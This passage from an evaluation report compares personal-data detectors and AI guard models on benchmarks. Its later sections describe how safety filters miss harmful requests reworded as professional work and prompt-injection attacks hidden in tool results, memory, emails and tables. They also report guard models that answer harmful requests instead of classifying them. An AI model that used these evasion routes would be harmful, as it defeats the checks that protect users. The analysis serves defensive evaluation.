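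All four filters had a rule that searched for the applicant's name, which was already stored in the company's system. They differed in how they found other personal data.

| Filter | Items caught | Median time per resume |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio, with added patterns | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| spaCy's name finder, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.5 ms |

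The pattern filter missed the names of all 100 references and nothing else. None of the filters masked a term that should have survived.

The timings are the more useful result. The median call to a language model in a comparable workload took 9,120 ms, so even the slowest filter adds only 0.4% to that time. Running that filter 20 times in one task would add about three-quarters of a second. Longer texts take more time, but the team estimates that the fastest of the three name-finding filters would take about 135 ms on a text ten times as long.

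The 100% is much weaker evidence. Every resume had the same layout, and the program picked the references from a list of five names. The shared rule already found the applicants, so the three better filters' whole advantage comes from repeatedly recognising those five names. The team also gave these filters a hand-made list of words to ignore, because spaCy had mistaken "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person and the filters would otherwise have masked that skill. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some items in real text.

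The pattern filter's failure is easier to generalise. If Anna's ticket mentions that her neighbour Greta Fontaine accepted the parcel, the filter will miss Greta's name because the shop has no record of her and no pattern fits the name.

### OpenAI's figures for Privacy Filter

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages, and on CredData, a collection of code files that contain credentials. The precision and recall figures below are calculated per token.

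| Test | Precision | Recall | F1, tokens | F1, whole spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| CredData (secrets only) | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 61.7% |

OpenAI corrected the dataset's labels because they left out many items that Privacy Filter had marked. GPT-5.4 reviewed these items and classified about 10,000 of them as personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all 100, and OpenAI then stopped counting the 10,000 items as errors. That seems fair, but the review covered only text that Privacy Filter had marked. A name that was neither labeled in the dataset nor marked by Privacy Filter still doesn't count as a miss, so the true recall may be lower than 98.1%.

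On CredData, the model found nearly all of the secret text, but a quarter of the tokens it marked weren't part of a secret. Its score for whole spans was much lower because it often found most of a credential but got the ends wrong. Masking such a span can leave a few characters of a key visible or remove some of the code beside it.

Counting tokens also makes recall look better than counting whole items does. If the model finds "12" and "St." in the address "12 3rd St." but misses "3rd", it gets credit for two of the three tokens without finding the whole address. OpenAI's breakdown by language appears to count whole items, since its F1 scores average 92.6%. Recall in that breakdown ranges from 93.7% for Dutch to 96.9% for French, so the 98% recall for tokens corresponds to roughly 96% for whole items.

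### One dataset, three scores

OpenAI's third dataset was SPY, a public collection of legal questions and medical consultations with invented personal data. Privacy Filter at first scored an F1 of only 54.5% on it. After OpenAI trained the model further on 1% of SPY's training texts, F1 rose to 87.9%, and with 10% it reached 96.2%.

Much of that gain comes from learning the dataset's unusual rules. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question. If a patient names her doctor, the doctor's name has no label, so marking it counts as a false positive. Training on 10% of the texts raised precision from 41.4% to 96.3%, partly because the model learned to ignore other people's details. A company that wants to protect everyone named in a ticket would not want the model to learn this. Recall also rose, from 79.5% to 96.0%, and OpenAI says that SPY's odd account numbers had lowered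 it before training. The experiment is good evidence that a company can teach the model its own policy with a modest number of labelled examples, but weaker evidence of how well the model protects people without that training.

Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs, which makes GLiNER2-PII, also tested it on 100 legal and 100 medical texts from SPY. It found 72.2% of the items in the legal texts and 68.1% in the medical ones, compared with 64.0% and 67.1% for Privacy Filter. The one-point lead on medical texts means little in a sample of 100. GLiNER2-PII had a clearer advantage in precision, at about 35% compared with 25% to 27%, though the missing labels make all precision figures on SPY too low.

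An outside researcher tested Privacy Filter on SPY as well. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 datasets without further training. That makes three sets of results for the same model on texts from the same collection:

| Tester | Texts | What counts as correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal and medical | Each token | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
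| Uppala | Legal | Exact span | 31.4% | 81.4% | 45.3% |
| Uppala | Medical | Exact span | 32.4% | 81.8% | 46.4% |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Legal | Exact span and type | 25.0% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Medical | Exact span and type | 27.1% | 67.1% | 38.6% |

Exact-span scoring counts a small boundary error as two errors. If the label covers "Anna Weber" and the model marks "Ms Anna Weber", that counts as both a false positive and a miss, even though masking the longer span hides the whole name. This helps explain why F1 is lower in the last four rows, but it can't be the only reason, because Uppala's recall is slightly higher than OpenAI's under the stricter rule. The testers also used different samples and matched the model's labels to SPY's differently.

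Minko and colleagues reported only recall on SPY, which avoided the problem with precision. Presidio found about 80% of names and 92% of email addresses, but only 66% to 68% of phone numbers and 34% to 39% of identity numbers. Of the versions of their own newer system that read labels and text together, the smallest found more phone and identity numbers than Presidio but fewer names (66% to 74%), which pattern matching can't find.

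### Results by type of business

Minko and colleagues also built their own test, PII-Bench, with 100 synthetic Russian texts from each of nine settings. Two people checked the labels. The table gives F1 scores for the same version of GLiNER Guard, first as part of the full system with its rules and then alone. A detection counts as correct only if its type, start and end all match the label.

| Setting | Full system | Model alone |
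|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 97.1% | 75.8% |
| General support | 94.4% | 38.0% |
| Recruiting and staff | 93.0% | 28.9% |
| Deliveries | 86.4% | 54.2% |
| Banking | 84.9% | 16.8% |
| Property | 79.8% | 21.2% |
| Longer dialogues | 76.6% | 29.9% |
| Car servicing | 74.9% | 30.0% |
| Telecoms | 72.3% | 24.0% |

Each setting has only 50 to 66 texts that contain personal data, so a difference of a few points may be chance. A range of 25 points is less likely to be. The full system averages 84.4%, but a telecoms company that relied on that average would expect too much.

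Some of the gap between the columns comes from scoring. The model alone has an F1 of 0.5% for addresses because it marks the city, street and flat number separately, while the test's labels treat the whole address as one span. When the system joins the parts, the score rises to 65.9%. Masking the separate parts would have hidden most of the same text, so less would leak than the 0.5% suggests.

Most of the other improvement comes from rules for items such as bank cards, tax numbers and access tokens, but on phone numbers the rules scored 60.4%, while the largest GLiNER Guard model scored 87.2% without them. Yashwant and colleagues recommend leaving all structured data to patterns. This worked perfectly on their resumes because they knew the format of every phone number in advance, which a shop with customers in several countries doesn't.

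Uppala's customer-support test is the closest to the shop's own work. On the English texts, Privacy Filter caught 84.1% of the labeled items (recall), but only 46.2% of what it marked was correct according to the labels (precision). Its F1 score of 59.6% was still well above Presidio's 43.0% and the 34.9% of an older general-purpose GLiNER model.

Uppala found that labelled examples from a company's own field can matter more than the choice of product. After he trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 100 German support texts, its F1 reached 82.8%, against 60.1% for Privacy Filter without that training. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted overlapping spans from it but required exact ones from Privacy Filter. XLM-RoBERTa also did much worse on SPY's medical texts, where it reached only 47.7% after training on all 3,592 examples.

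### Why the scores differ so much

The clearest evidence about labels comes from Cisco, because its researchers changed only the labels. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) wrote detailed definitions of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel two public datasets to match. Under their definitions, most numbers need some context to be labeled. One dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but nothing in the sentence suggests a passport, so the new labels leave it out.

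Cisco's own detector found 92.3% of US social security numbers under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones, though its output was the same in both cases. The new labels can also lower a score. NVIDIA's GLiNER model found 99.5% of network addresses under the second dataset's original labels but 72.1% under Cisco's, which also count addresses inside web links.

Both sets of labels are debatable. Hsu and Berlin used two other models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, to check a sample of the identifiers that the new labels had removed from the first dataset. The models' answers matched the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. A company that wants to hide every string that could be a passport number might prefer the original labels, under which the same product has a much lower recall.

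Nearly all of these tests use synthetic text, which is another reason for caution. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) warns that synthetic data can give overly optimistic results if it lacks the errors and ambiguity of real writing. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) measured differences between synthetic and real veterinary notes. Among the notes with personal data, every synthetic one contained a person's name, compared with 76% of the real ones used for training. No synthetic note repeated an identifier, while 15.5% of the real ones did.

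Test sets also contain far more personal data than ordinary files. In PII-Bench, 79% of the texts contain some. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found sensitive personal data in only 4% of 400,000 scanned documents from tobacco-industry archives. This affects precision even if the detector behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose a detector correctly flags 98% of texts with personal data and wrongly flags 2% of those without. In 1,000 texts, the results would be:

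| Share of texts with personal data | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 774 | 4 | 99% |
| 4% | 39 | 19 | 67% |

Hsu and Berlin dealt with this by setting each detector's thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them for each type of data. At those thresholds, and using Cisco's labels, Privacy Filter found 99% of email addresses in both datasets, but 95% of phone numbers in one and 87% in the other. These figures are more useful to a company than F1 alone because they show the recall it can get while keeping false alarms tolerable.

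Finally, developers tend to do well on tests they design. Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under Cisco's labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. This can happen without cheating, because a team naturally trains its model and labels its test by the same idea of personal data. Outside testers have scored OpenAI's Privacy Filter lower than OpenAI did. Uppala measured an F1 of 85.5% on a sample of PII-Masking-300k, where OpenAI had reported 92.6% for whole spans after some automatic cleaning of the labels. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 58.7% on the 100 sample texts that OpenAI supplies with the model.

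### Fifty items in one task

A guardrail with high recall still misses many personal details when an agent handles a lot of data. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) tested a masking system on texts containing 11,322 personal details. The system detected 97.9% of them and missed about 240. It replaced only 95.2% of those it detected, so about 93% of the total were protected.

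The shop's agent could easily read 50 personal details in one task if it opens a customer's record and several old tickets. If the detector has a 98% chance of finding each one, and the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of such tasks, it misses at least one detail.

| Recall per item | All of 10 items caught | All of 50 items caught | All of 100 items caught |
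|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.6% | 96% | 82% | 67% |

The first and last rows show realistic limits for good tools. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) lists recall figures for tools that remove personal data from text, many of them built for health records. Most figures are between 95% and 98%, and the highest is 99.6%. In one of the evaluations it cites, 95% was considered acceptable for highly sensitive health information. At that rate, a tool would catch every item in a 50-item task only about once in 13 attempts.

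In practice, misses are not independent. Suppose the 50 items are five names that appear ten times each, and the detector finds a name either everywhere or nowhere. The chance of a task with no misses then rises to 90% (0.98⁵), but each missed name is exposed ten times. The average is still one missed item per task, the same as with independent misses. Real text probably falls between these two cases, because a model may recognise a name after "Dear" and miss it in a list.

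Once a detector has found "Greta Fontaine" in one ticket, ordinary software can search for that name in everything else the agent reads during the task. It can also search for names from the shop's customer database, as the ManpowerGroup filters did with applicants. Neither search helps with a name that appears only once and isn't in the shop's records.

The table also doesn't show which items the detectors miss. Average recall can hide much lower recall on the most sensitive data, as *REDACT* (2026) found for Presidio. If misses are independent, the shop would need a detector with 99.9% recall on each item to have a 95% chance of catching all 50.

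## Which personal data and secrets do they miss?

Missing a diagnosis is worse than missing a city, but tests suggest that some detectors are more likely to miss the diagnosis. They reliably find numbers with a fixed format, but often miss health information, passwords, addresses and values that nothing in the text explains.

### The most sensitive types

*REDACT* describes a benchmark that the software company ServiceNow published in June 2026. A language model wrote 13,427 fictional records in 25 languages, including emails, chat transcripts and support tickets. They contain 324,078 labelled items of 51 types, each with one of three levels of sensitivity. The team ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. In the main score, a finding counted as correct if it overlapped a labelled item of the same type.

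| Detector | F1, overlapping spans | F1, exact spans | Recall, most sensitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 19.5% | 14.5% | 7% |
| GLiNER | 32.0% | 29.3% | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 51.2% | 17.1% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 55.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 77% |

The most sensitive level covers health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these items, compared with 23% of those at the lowest level, such as cities and job titles. The other four detectors had their highest recall on the most sensitive level. If Anna mentions her chemotherapy, the two large language models would probably detect it, but Presidio probably wouldn't.

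Presidio's scores are low partly because its main list has no labels for much of what the benchmark contains, including gender, marital status, job title and diagnosis. Every such item counts as a miss. Its NRP label combines religion, politics and nationality, while the benchmark has a separate type for each, so a correct detection may count under the wrong type. Presidio is also at a disadvantage because only 40 of the 1,000 records are in English, and Uppala notes that its support for other languages depends on whether spaCy has a model for them.

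A shop that only wants to hide names and card numbers can therefore ignore the 19.5%, but a clinic that has to hide diagnoses can't, because the data gets through whether or not the tool was designed to detect it.

Privacy Filter's 57% looks surprisingly good for a model with no label for health or religion. The ServiceNow team attributes much of the score to the model's broad labels for ID and account numbers, and says religion remained difficult. This is puzzling, because the benchmark's own rules put ID and account numbers at the middle level. The score is not evidence that Privacy Filter can recognise a diagnosis. Its F1 for exact spans is probably low partly because the benchmark labels each full name and also the first and last names within it, and Privacy Filter can't mark overlapping spans.

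The sensitivity levels are also uncertain. Two people checked 510 items and agreed about the level in 90.5% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.25. This weakens comparisons between levels. It matters less for comparisons between detectors, since all five were scored against the same labels, and a few disputed labels can't explain a gap between 7% and 77%.

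The test may also have been easy for the language models. The team warns that generated text can state a person's religion or illness in distinctive words, whereas a real customer might mention only a hospital ward or a drug.

Coverage is also a problem in real documents. Larson and Leach recorded eleven sensitive types by hand in scanned documents, then tested Presidio and three commercial services. None of the four tools could detect seven of the eleven types. The tools did better on social security numbers, which have a fixed format. Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained one, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's 70%.

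Incomplete values, such as a surname with an initial or the last four digits of a number, are another weakness. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 2% of them, compared with 23% of complete values. A pattern written to match a whole number can't match just four of its digits. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the incomplete values and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Some of these misses are harmless, because many companies deliberately leave the last four digits of a card visible. Presidio also found only 7% of the benchmark's "obfuscated" items, but that figure is hard to interpret because the group includes names already replaced with a marker such as "[NAME]", and missing a marker leaks nothing.

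### Values that nothing explains

A string of ten digits may be a phone number, an order number or an account number, and often only the surrounding words show which it is. OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on these context cues, using about 1,200 short English texts for each of three conditions. The cue came before the value (for example, "This is my home landline number"), came after it, or was absent.

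| Recall | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Web addresses | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Street and other addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

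Email addresses hardly need a cue, because the @ sign identifies them, but phone numbers and dates need one, since many harmless numbers look like them. A cue after the value helped much less than one before it, although the model can use words on both sides. People usually write the cue first, so the training data may contain few examples of the other order.

The model may have given some of the missed phone numbers a different label, such as `account_number`, which had a precision of only 75% in the texts without cues. A filter that masks every type the model detects would still hide those numbers. The model missed most addresses even with a cue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

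The exact figures are also uncertain, because another table in OpenAI's documentation gives a recall of 95.6%, not 86.3%, for the same number of English examples with a cue before the value. Recall without a cue is much lower than either figure.

Agents constantly encounter values without surrounding text in tool results, where a JSON key such as "phone" may be the only clue to what the value is. A gateway that inspects keys and values separately, as AISIX does, can't use the key to identify the value.

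Detectors can also miss a value when the cue is too far from it. In OpenAI's test with the code word "marigold", Privacy Filter's recall fell as the distance between the cue and the value grew. Something similar could happen in a spreadsheet where the word "phone" appears only once, above a column of a thousand numbers. In the later rows, the detector would have only the format and the neighbouring cells to go on. The shop's software could repeat the column name beside each value before the check.

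### Passwords and keys

Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the secret text in CredData's code files, far more than in the short texts above. Much of the difference is probably because programmers usually give a stored value a descriptive name. In an email, a password may appear alone on a line. If a person chose it, it may be an ordinary word, and no detector can recognise it as a password from its characters alone.

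Access keys are easier to detect when a service gives all its keys the same format, but the detector has to know that format. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss new kinds of credentials, tokens specific to one project, and secrets that the surrounding code splits into parts. The filter can also wrongly flag sample keys and hashes as secrets, because they look as random as real keys.

In Jathanna's test, SurrogateShield found 32 API keys and 197 addresses, two types of data he considers outside Presidio's scope. A company can cancel a leaked key, unlike a leaked diagnosis, but only if it knows about the leak. A detector that misses the key won't log it.

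### Unfamiliar names and languages

Names and addresses vary between cultures much more than email addresses do. On the English customer-support texts, Uppala measured an F1 of 97.5% for email addresses and 92.0% for phone numbers, but 39.4% for names and 30.4% for addresses. False positives and boundary errors also lower F1, so the low scores for names and addresses don't mean that most of them would leak.

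OpenAI says Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and names with many titles. It is more likely to miss people whose names were rare in its training data. The shop's filter could therefore protect some groups of customers less well than others, even if its average recall is high.

OpenAI also ran two tests in languages outside PII-Masking-300k. One used synthetic texts in roughly that dataset's format, and the other used short texts with a cue before each value. English scored 95.6% in the second test.

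| Language | Recall, longer synthetic texts | Recall, short texts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 76.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| Russian | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| Korean | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Turkish | 88.3% | 71.5% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Hausa | 80.1% | not tested |

Turkish and Hausa have the lowest scores in their respective columns even though both are now usually written in Latin letters, so the alphabet doesn't explain these results. Portuguese had the highest recall of all 13 languages in the first test but was in the middle of the second, so a company can't assume that one published figure for a language applies to its own messages. Korean had the best recall of the languages added in the second test partly because the model marked so much, and its precision there was only 65.1%.

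Uppala found a much steeper fall on names in news and encyclopedia text, where F1 was 39.7% in English, 3.8% in Persian and 2.7% in Ukrainian. He found that the scores didn't consistently drop as the model split words into more tokens. Persian words split into only slightly more tokens than English ones, while Hindi words split into more than Persian ones, yet F1 was much higher in Hindi, at 26.8%. He thinks gaps in the training data are the most plausible cause, though he couldn't measure them.

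Privacy Filter would probably do better on customer messages than on this test, because encyclopedias mostly name public figures and OpenAI designed the model to mark private people. But that doesn't easily explain why the model scored so much lower in Ukrainian than in English, so a company with Ukrainian customers should test it before relying on it.

### Untidy text

Customers leave out punctuation, misspell words and type on phones. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) filled templates with invented data to create 100 tidy English texts and 560 untidy ones, which had problems such as typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation and words from another language. The table shows recall for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that a company can run itself.

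| Type | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, untidy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Places | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |

Presidio missed card numbers whose irregular spacing or missing separators didn't fit its pattern, and phone numbers with extensions. Many of the places it missed were invented towns, such as "Salaston", that no model could have learned. Real towns should be somewhat easier to detect.

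Many of Qwen's misses would not cause a leak. It labelled card numbers as social security numbers and included towns in the street address, but a filter that masks all types of data would still hide both. A more serious problem is that Qwen returned invalid JSON for 14 of the 560 texts, so the software received no findings for them. If the filter lets messages through when a check fails, those texts would pass unmasked.

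OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on harder formats, which people may use by accident, for convenience or to avoid a filter.

| Format | Number of texts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 27.3% | 69.4% |
| Line breaks inside the value | 219 | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| Look-alike symbols | 247 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
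| Punctuation in addresses written as words | 85 | 56.1% | 97.6% |

OpenAI didn't report results for the same texts in normal formatting, so the table can't show how much each format lowers the scores. Recall is lowest for spacing and spelled-out digits, probably because they change how a number normally looks.

In other cases, precision suffers more than recall. The model marked words from the phonetic alphabet used for spelling aloud, such as Charlie and Oscar, as people. It also labelled two fragments of a web address as names when line breaks split the address. In OpenAI's example, those fragments were the parts that identified the person, so masking them would have hidden the sensitive information. But the agent would have seen placeholders for two people where the message contained one link.

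Recall was also low, at 68.7%, on 178 texts that described a personal value as something harmless. Misleading descriptions like these can cause a detector that relies on cues to miss personal data.

### Partial remedies

Some characters exist in several versions that look almost the same but have different codes, such as ordinary and full-width letters, so a pattern written for one version misses the others. Normalisation converts characters to a standard form before the check. OpenAI's Contains PII check does this automatically and also removes invisible characters that could stop a pattern from matching.

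Standard normalisation doesn't merge similar-looking letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Laravel AI Guardrails' *Prompt normalization & confusables*, documentation for an open-source package, describes an extra step that converts such letters to a common form. This step could garble a genuine Russian name, so it would be safer to run it on a copy of the text used only for detection. Neither step helps with digits written as words.

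Encoding hides data more completely because it changes the characters themselves. Software often does this for ordinary technical reasons, such as putting an email address into a link. Contains PII can decode three common formats (Base64, URL encoding and hexadecimal), but OpenAI leaves this off by default. When it is on, the JavaScript version decodes text that looks encoded, runs its patterns again and masks the original encoded text if it finds a match. The check still finds only the types of data it recognises in plain text, so decoding a customer's name doesn't help if the check can't recognise names.

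Local patterns can cover a company's own customer numbers, token formats and phone extensions. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest collecting missed items from real traffic and using them to write new patterns or retrain models. They advise rerunning all earlier tests after each change, because a model retrained on new failures can do worse on cases it used to handle well. Looser patterns cause more false positives. If the shop accepts any spacing between the digits of a card number, its pattern will match more order numbers, although the Luhn check would remove about nine in ten of them.

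A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Adding spaCy to a standard Presidio setup would not help with names and places, because Presidio already uses spaCy to find them, and the two had identical recall for these categories in Zafar and Nowaczyk's test. Adding Qwen is more promising. On untidy text, Presidio missed 4.9% of names and Qwen missed 22.3%, so together they would miss about 1.1% if their misses were independent. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining detectors this way but did not test it. The real gain may be smaller, and the company would have to accept the false positives of both detectors.

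The same approach may be useful for languages with little training data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combined patterns with language models for 13 such language and country settings.

The two strongest detectors in *REDACT*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, run only as outside services, so they are of limited use as a second check for a company that wants to keep its data in-house. A model that runs in-house avoids sending data out, but the company would have to test whether the model's recall comes close to theirs.

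Even a company that develops its own detector can let sensitive details through. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still reach the contractors. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own privacy work, but it is unclear whether that version filtered these conversations.

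## How reliable are filters for harmful content and malicious instructions?

Filters for harmful content do well on many published tests, but their scores can fall sharply on unfamiliar wording or on text from an agent's tools. Harmful content is harder to define than a phone number, and someone who wants to misuse an agent can reword a message until it passes the filter.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

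*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
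| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell more than any other model's on new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or a company security check. Young suggests that the models may have learned the style of the public tests or seen the test prompts in training, though he says his data can't prove this.

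Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through scores lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. This explains the whole fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B. Young's figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The mix doesn't explain the fall for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

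Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, so Young suggests it may be a better choice where a company expects new attacks. But its accuracy was low to begin with. It caught half of the harmful prompts and failed to clear a third of the harmless ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B was almost as accurate on the new prompts and far better on the public ones. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the test can't show which of these two models is more accurate on new prompts. A fall of 57 points is too large for that margin to explain.

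A more serious limit is that Young is the only author and the new prompts were written for the study. He acknowledges that this may favour styles of attack he expected to work. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. This could be the start of a fraud, but real suppliers also ask it and a guard model cannot check who is writing, so letting the question through is a mistake only if the company's policy is to block it.

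The format of the instructions could also have affected the scores, because guard models are trained on a particular one. Young tried seven formats on five of the models. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored between 48.6% and 69.3%, so using the wrong format could lower its score by about 20 points. Qwen3Guard-8B's score varied by only one point. This makes format an unlikely cause of Qwen3Guard's fall, although he ran the check on all the prompts together.

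Two models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young says this can turn a guardrail into a source of harmful content. In most systems, though, only software reads a guard model's output, so the likelier problem is a missing verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which leaves about 38% with no verdict that Young's software could read. Those prompts reach the agent if the guardrail fails open and are blocked if it fails closed.

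### Newer versions

Newer versions of guard models aren't reliably better. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, compares several open models on ten measures. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on eight of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which is half the size of the company's older safety model, scored lower than that model on six measures and higher on four. The paper flags two of the older model's scores for a possible leak of test material, the same problem that Young suspected.

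*AprielGuard* reports that, on public tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 48% of attempts to manipulate a model and Llama Guard 3 caught 37%, while their recall for harmful content was almost the same. A company can't tell from the version number how well the filter will work on its own traffic.

False positives vary just as much. Young found that Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B failed to clear 12% of harmless prompts. In *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a competing filter, the same Granite model flagged 54.9% of 532 texts labelled as safe, and Semalith's own filter flagged 47.4%. Since two unrelated filters both flagged about half of the texts, the texts or their labels are probably unusual. The 54.9% figure is a poor estimate of how often Granite would block an ordinary customer, and any single false-positive rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless texts.

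Young's test also predates some current models. *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 release that can explain its verdicts and accept a company's own risk categories. Its makers trained it on 2.8 million examples, more than twice as many as Qwen3Guard's. A larger training set may cover more kinds of wording, but it also makes overlap with public tests more likely, so a company would learn more by testing the model on unpublished prompts.

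### Text from an agent's work

Most guard models were trained on conversations, but an agent's records also contain plans, tool calls and tool results. ServiceNow's team built a private test of 4,326 such records, some with attacks placed in tool inputs, stored memory or messages between agents. The table compares the manipulation results on this test with the team's results on public tests.

| Model | Public tests: attacks caught | Public tests: false positives | Agent records: attacks caught | Agent records: false positives |
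|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 48% | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 77% | 17% | 75% | 71% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 81% | 16% | 82% | 90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 41% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 44% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 1% |

The two Granite models fail in opposite ways. The 5B model flags nearly everything, and clean records slightly more often than attacks, so its verdict is useless here. The newer 8B model rarely flags clean records but misses four attacks in five. A company that upgraded from the 5B to the 8B model would see its false alarms almost disappear and might think the problem was solved.

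Prompt Guard's 71% is probably due to the length of the records, which can be up to 32,000 tokens long. The model has to process them in short pieces, and each piece adds another chance of a false positive.

AprielGuard's result calls for caution because ServiceNow trained the model on synthetic agent records and then tested it on others that the same team designed, using the same definitions of an attack. The other models had no such preparation. The table is good evidence that training on conversations doesn't carry over well to agent records, but it can't show how AprielGuard would do on another company's records. Having the model write out its reasoning first lowered the share of attacks it caught from 91% to 84%, and in a separate test on 282 long documents it lowered recall for harmful content from 96% to 78%.

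In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai used public data to test small detectors built to find malicious instructions. The attacks were hidden in emails and tables, two formats that an agent's tools often return. The harmless texts were about 11,000 ordinary prompts from another dataset. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
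|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| deepset's detector | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6–7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |

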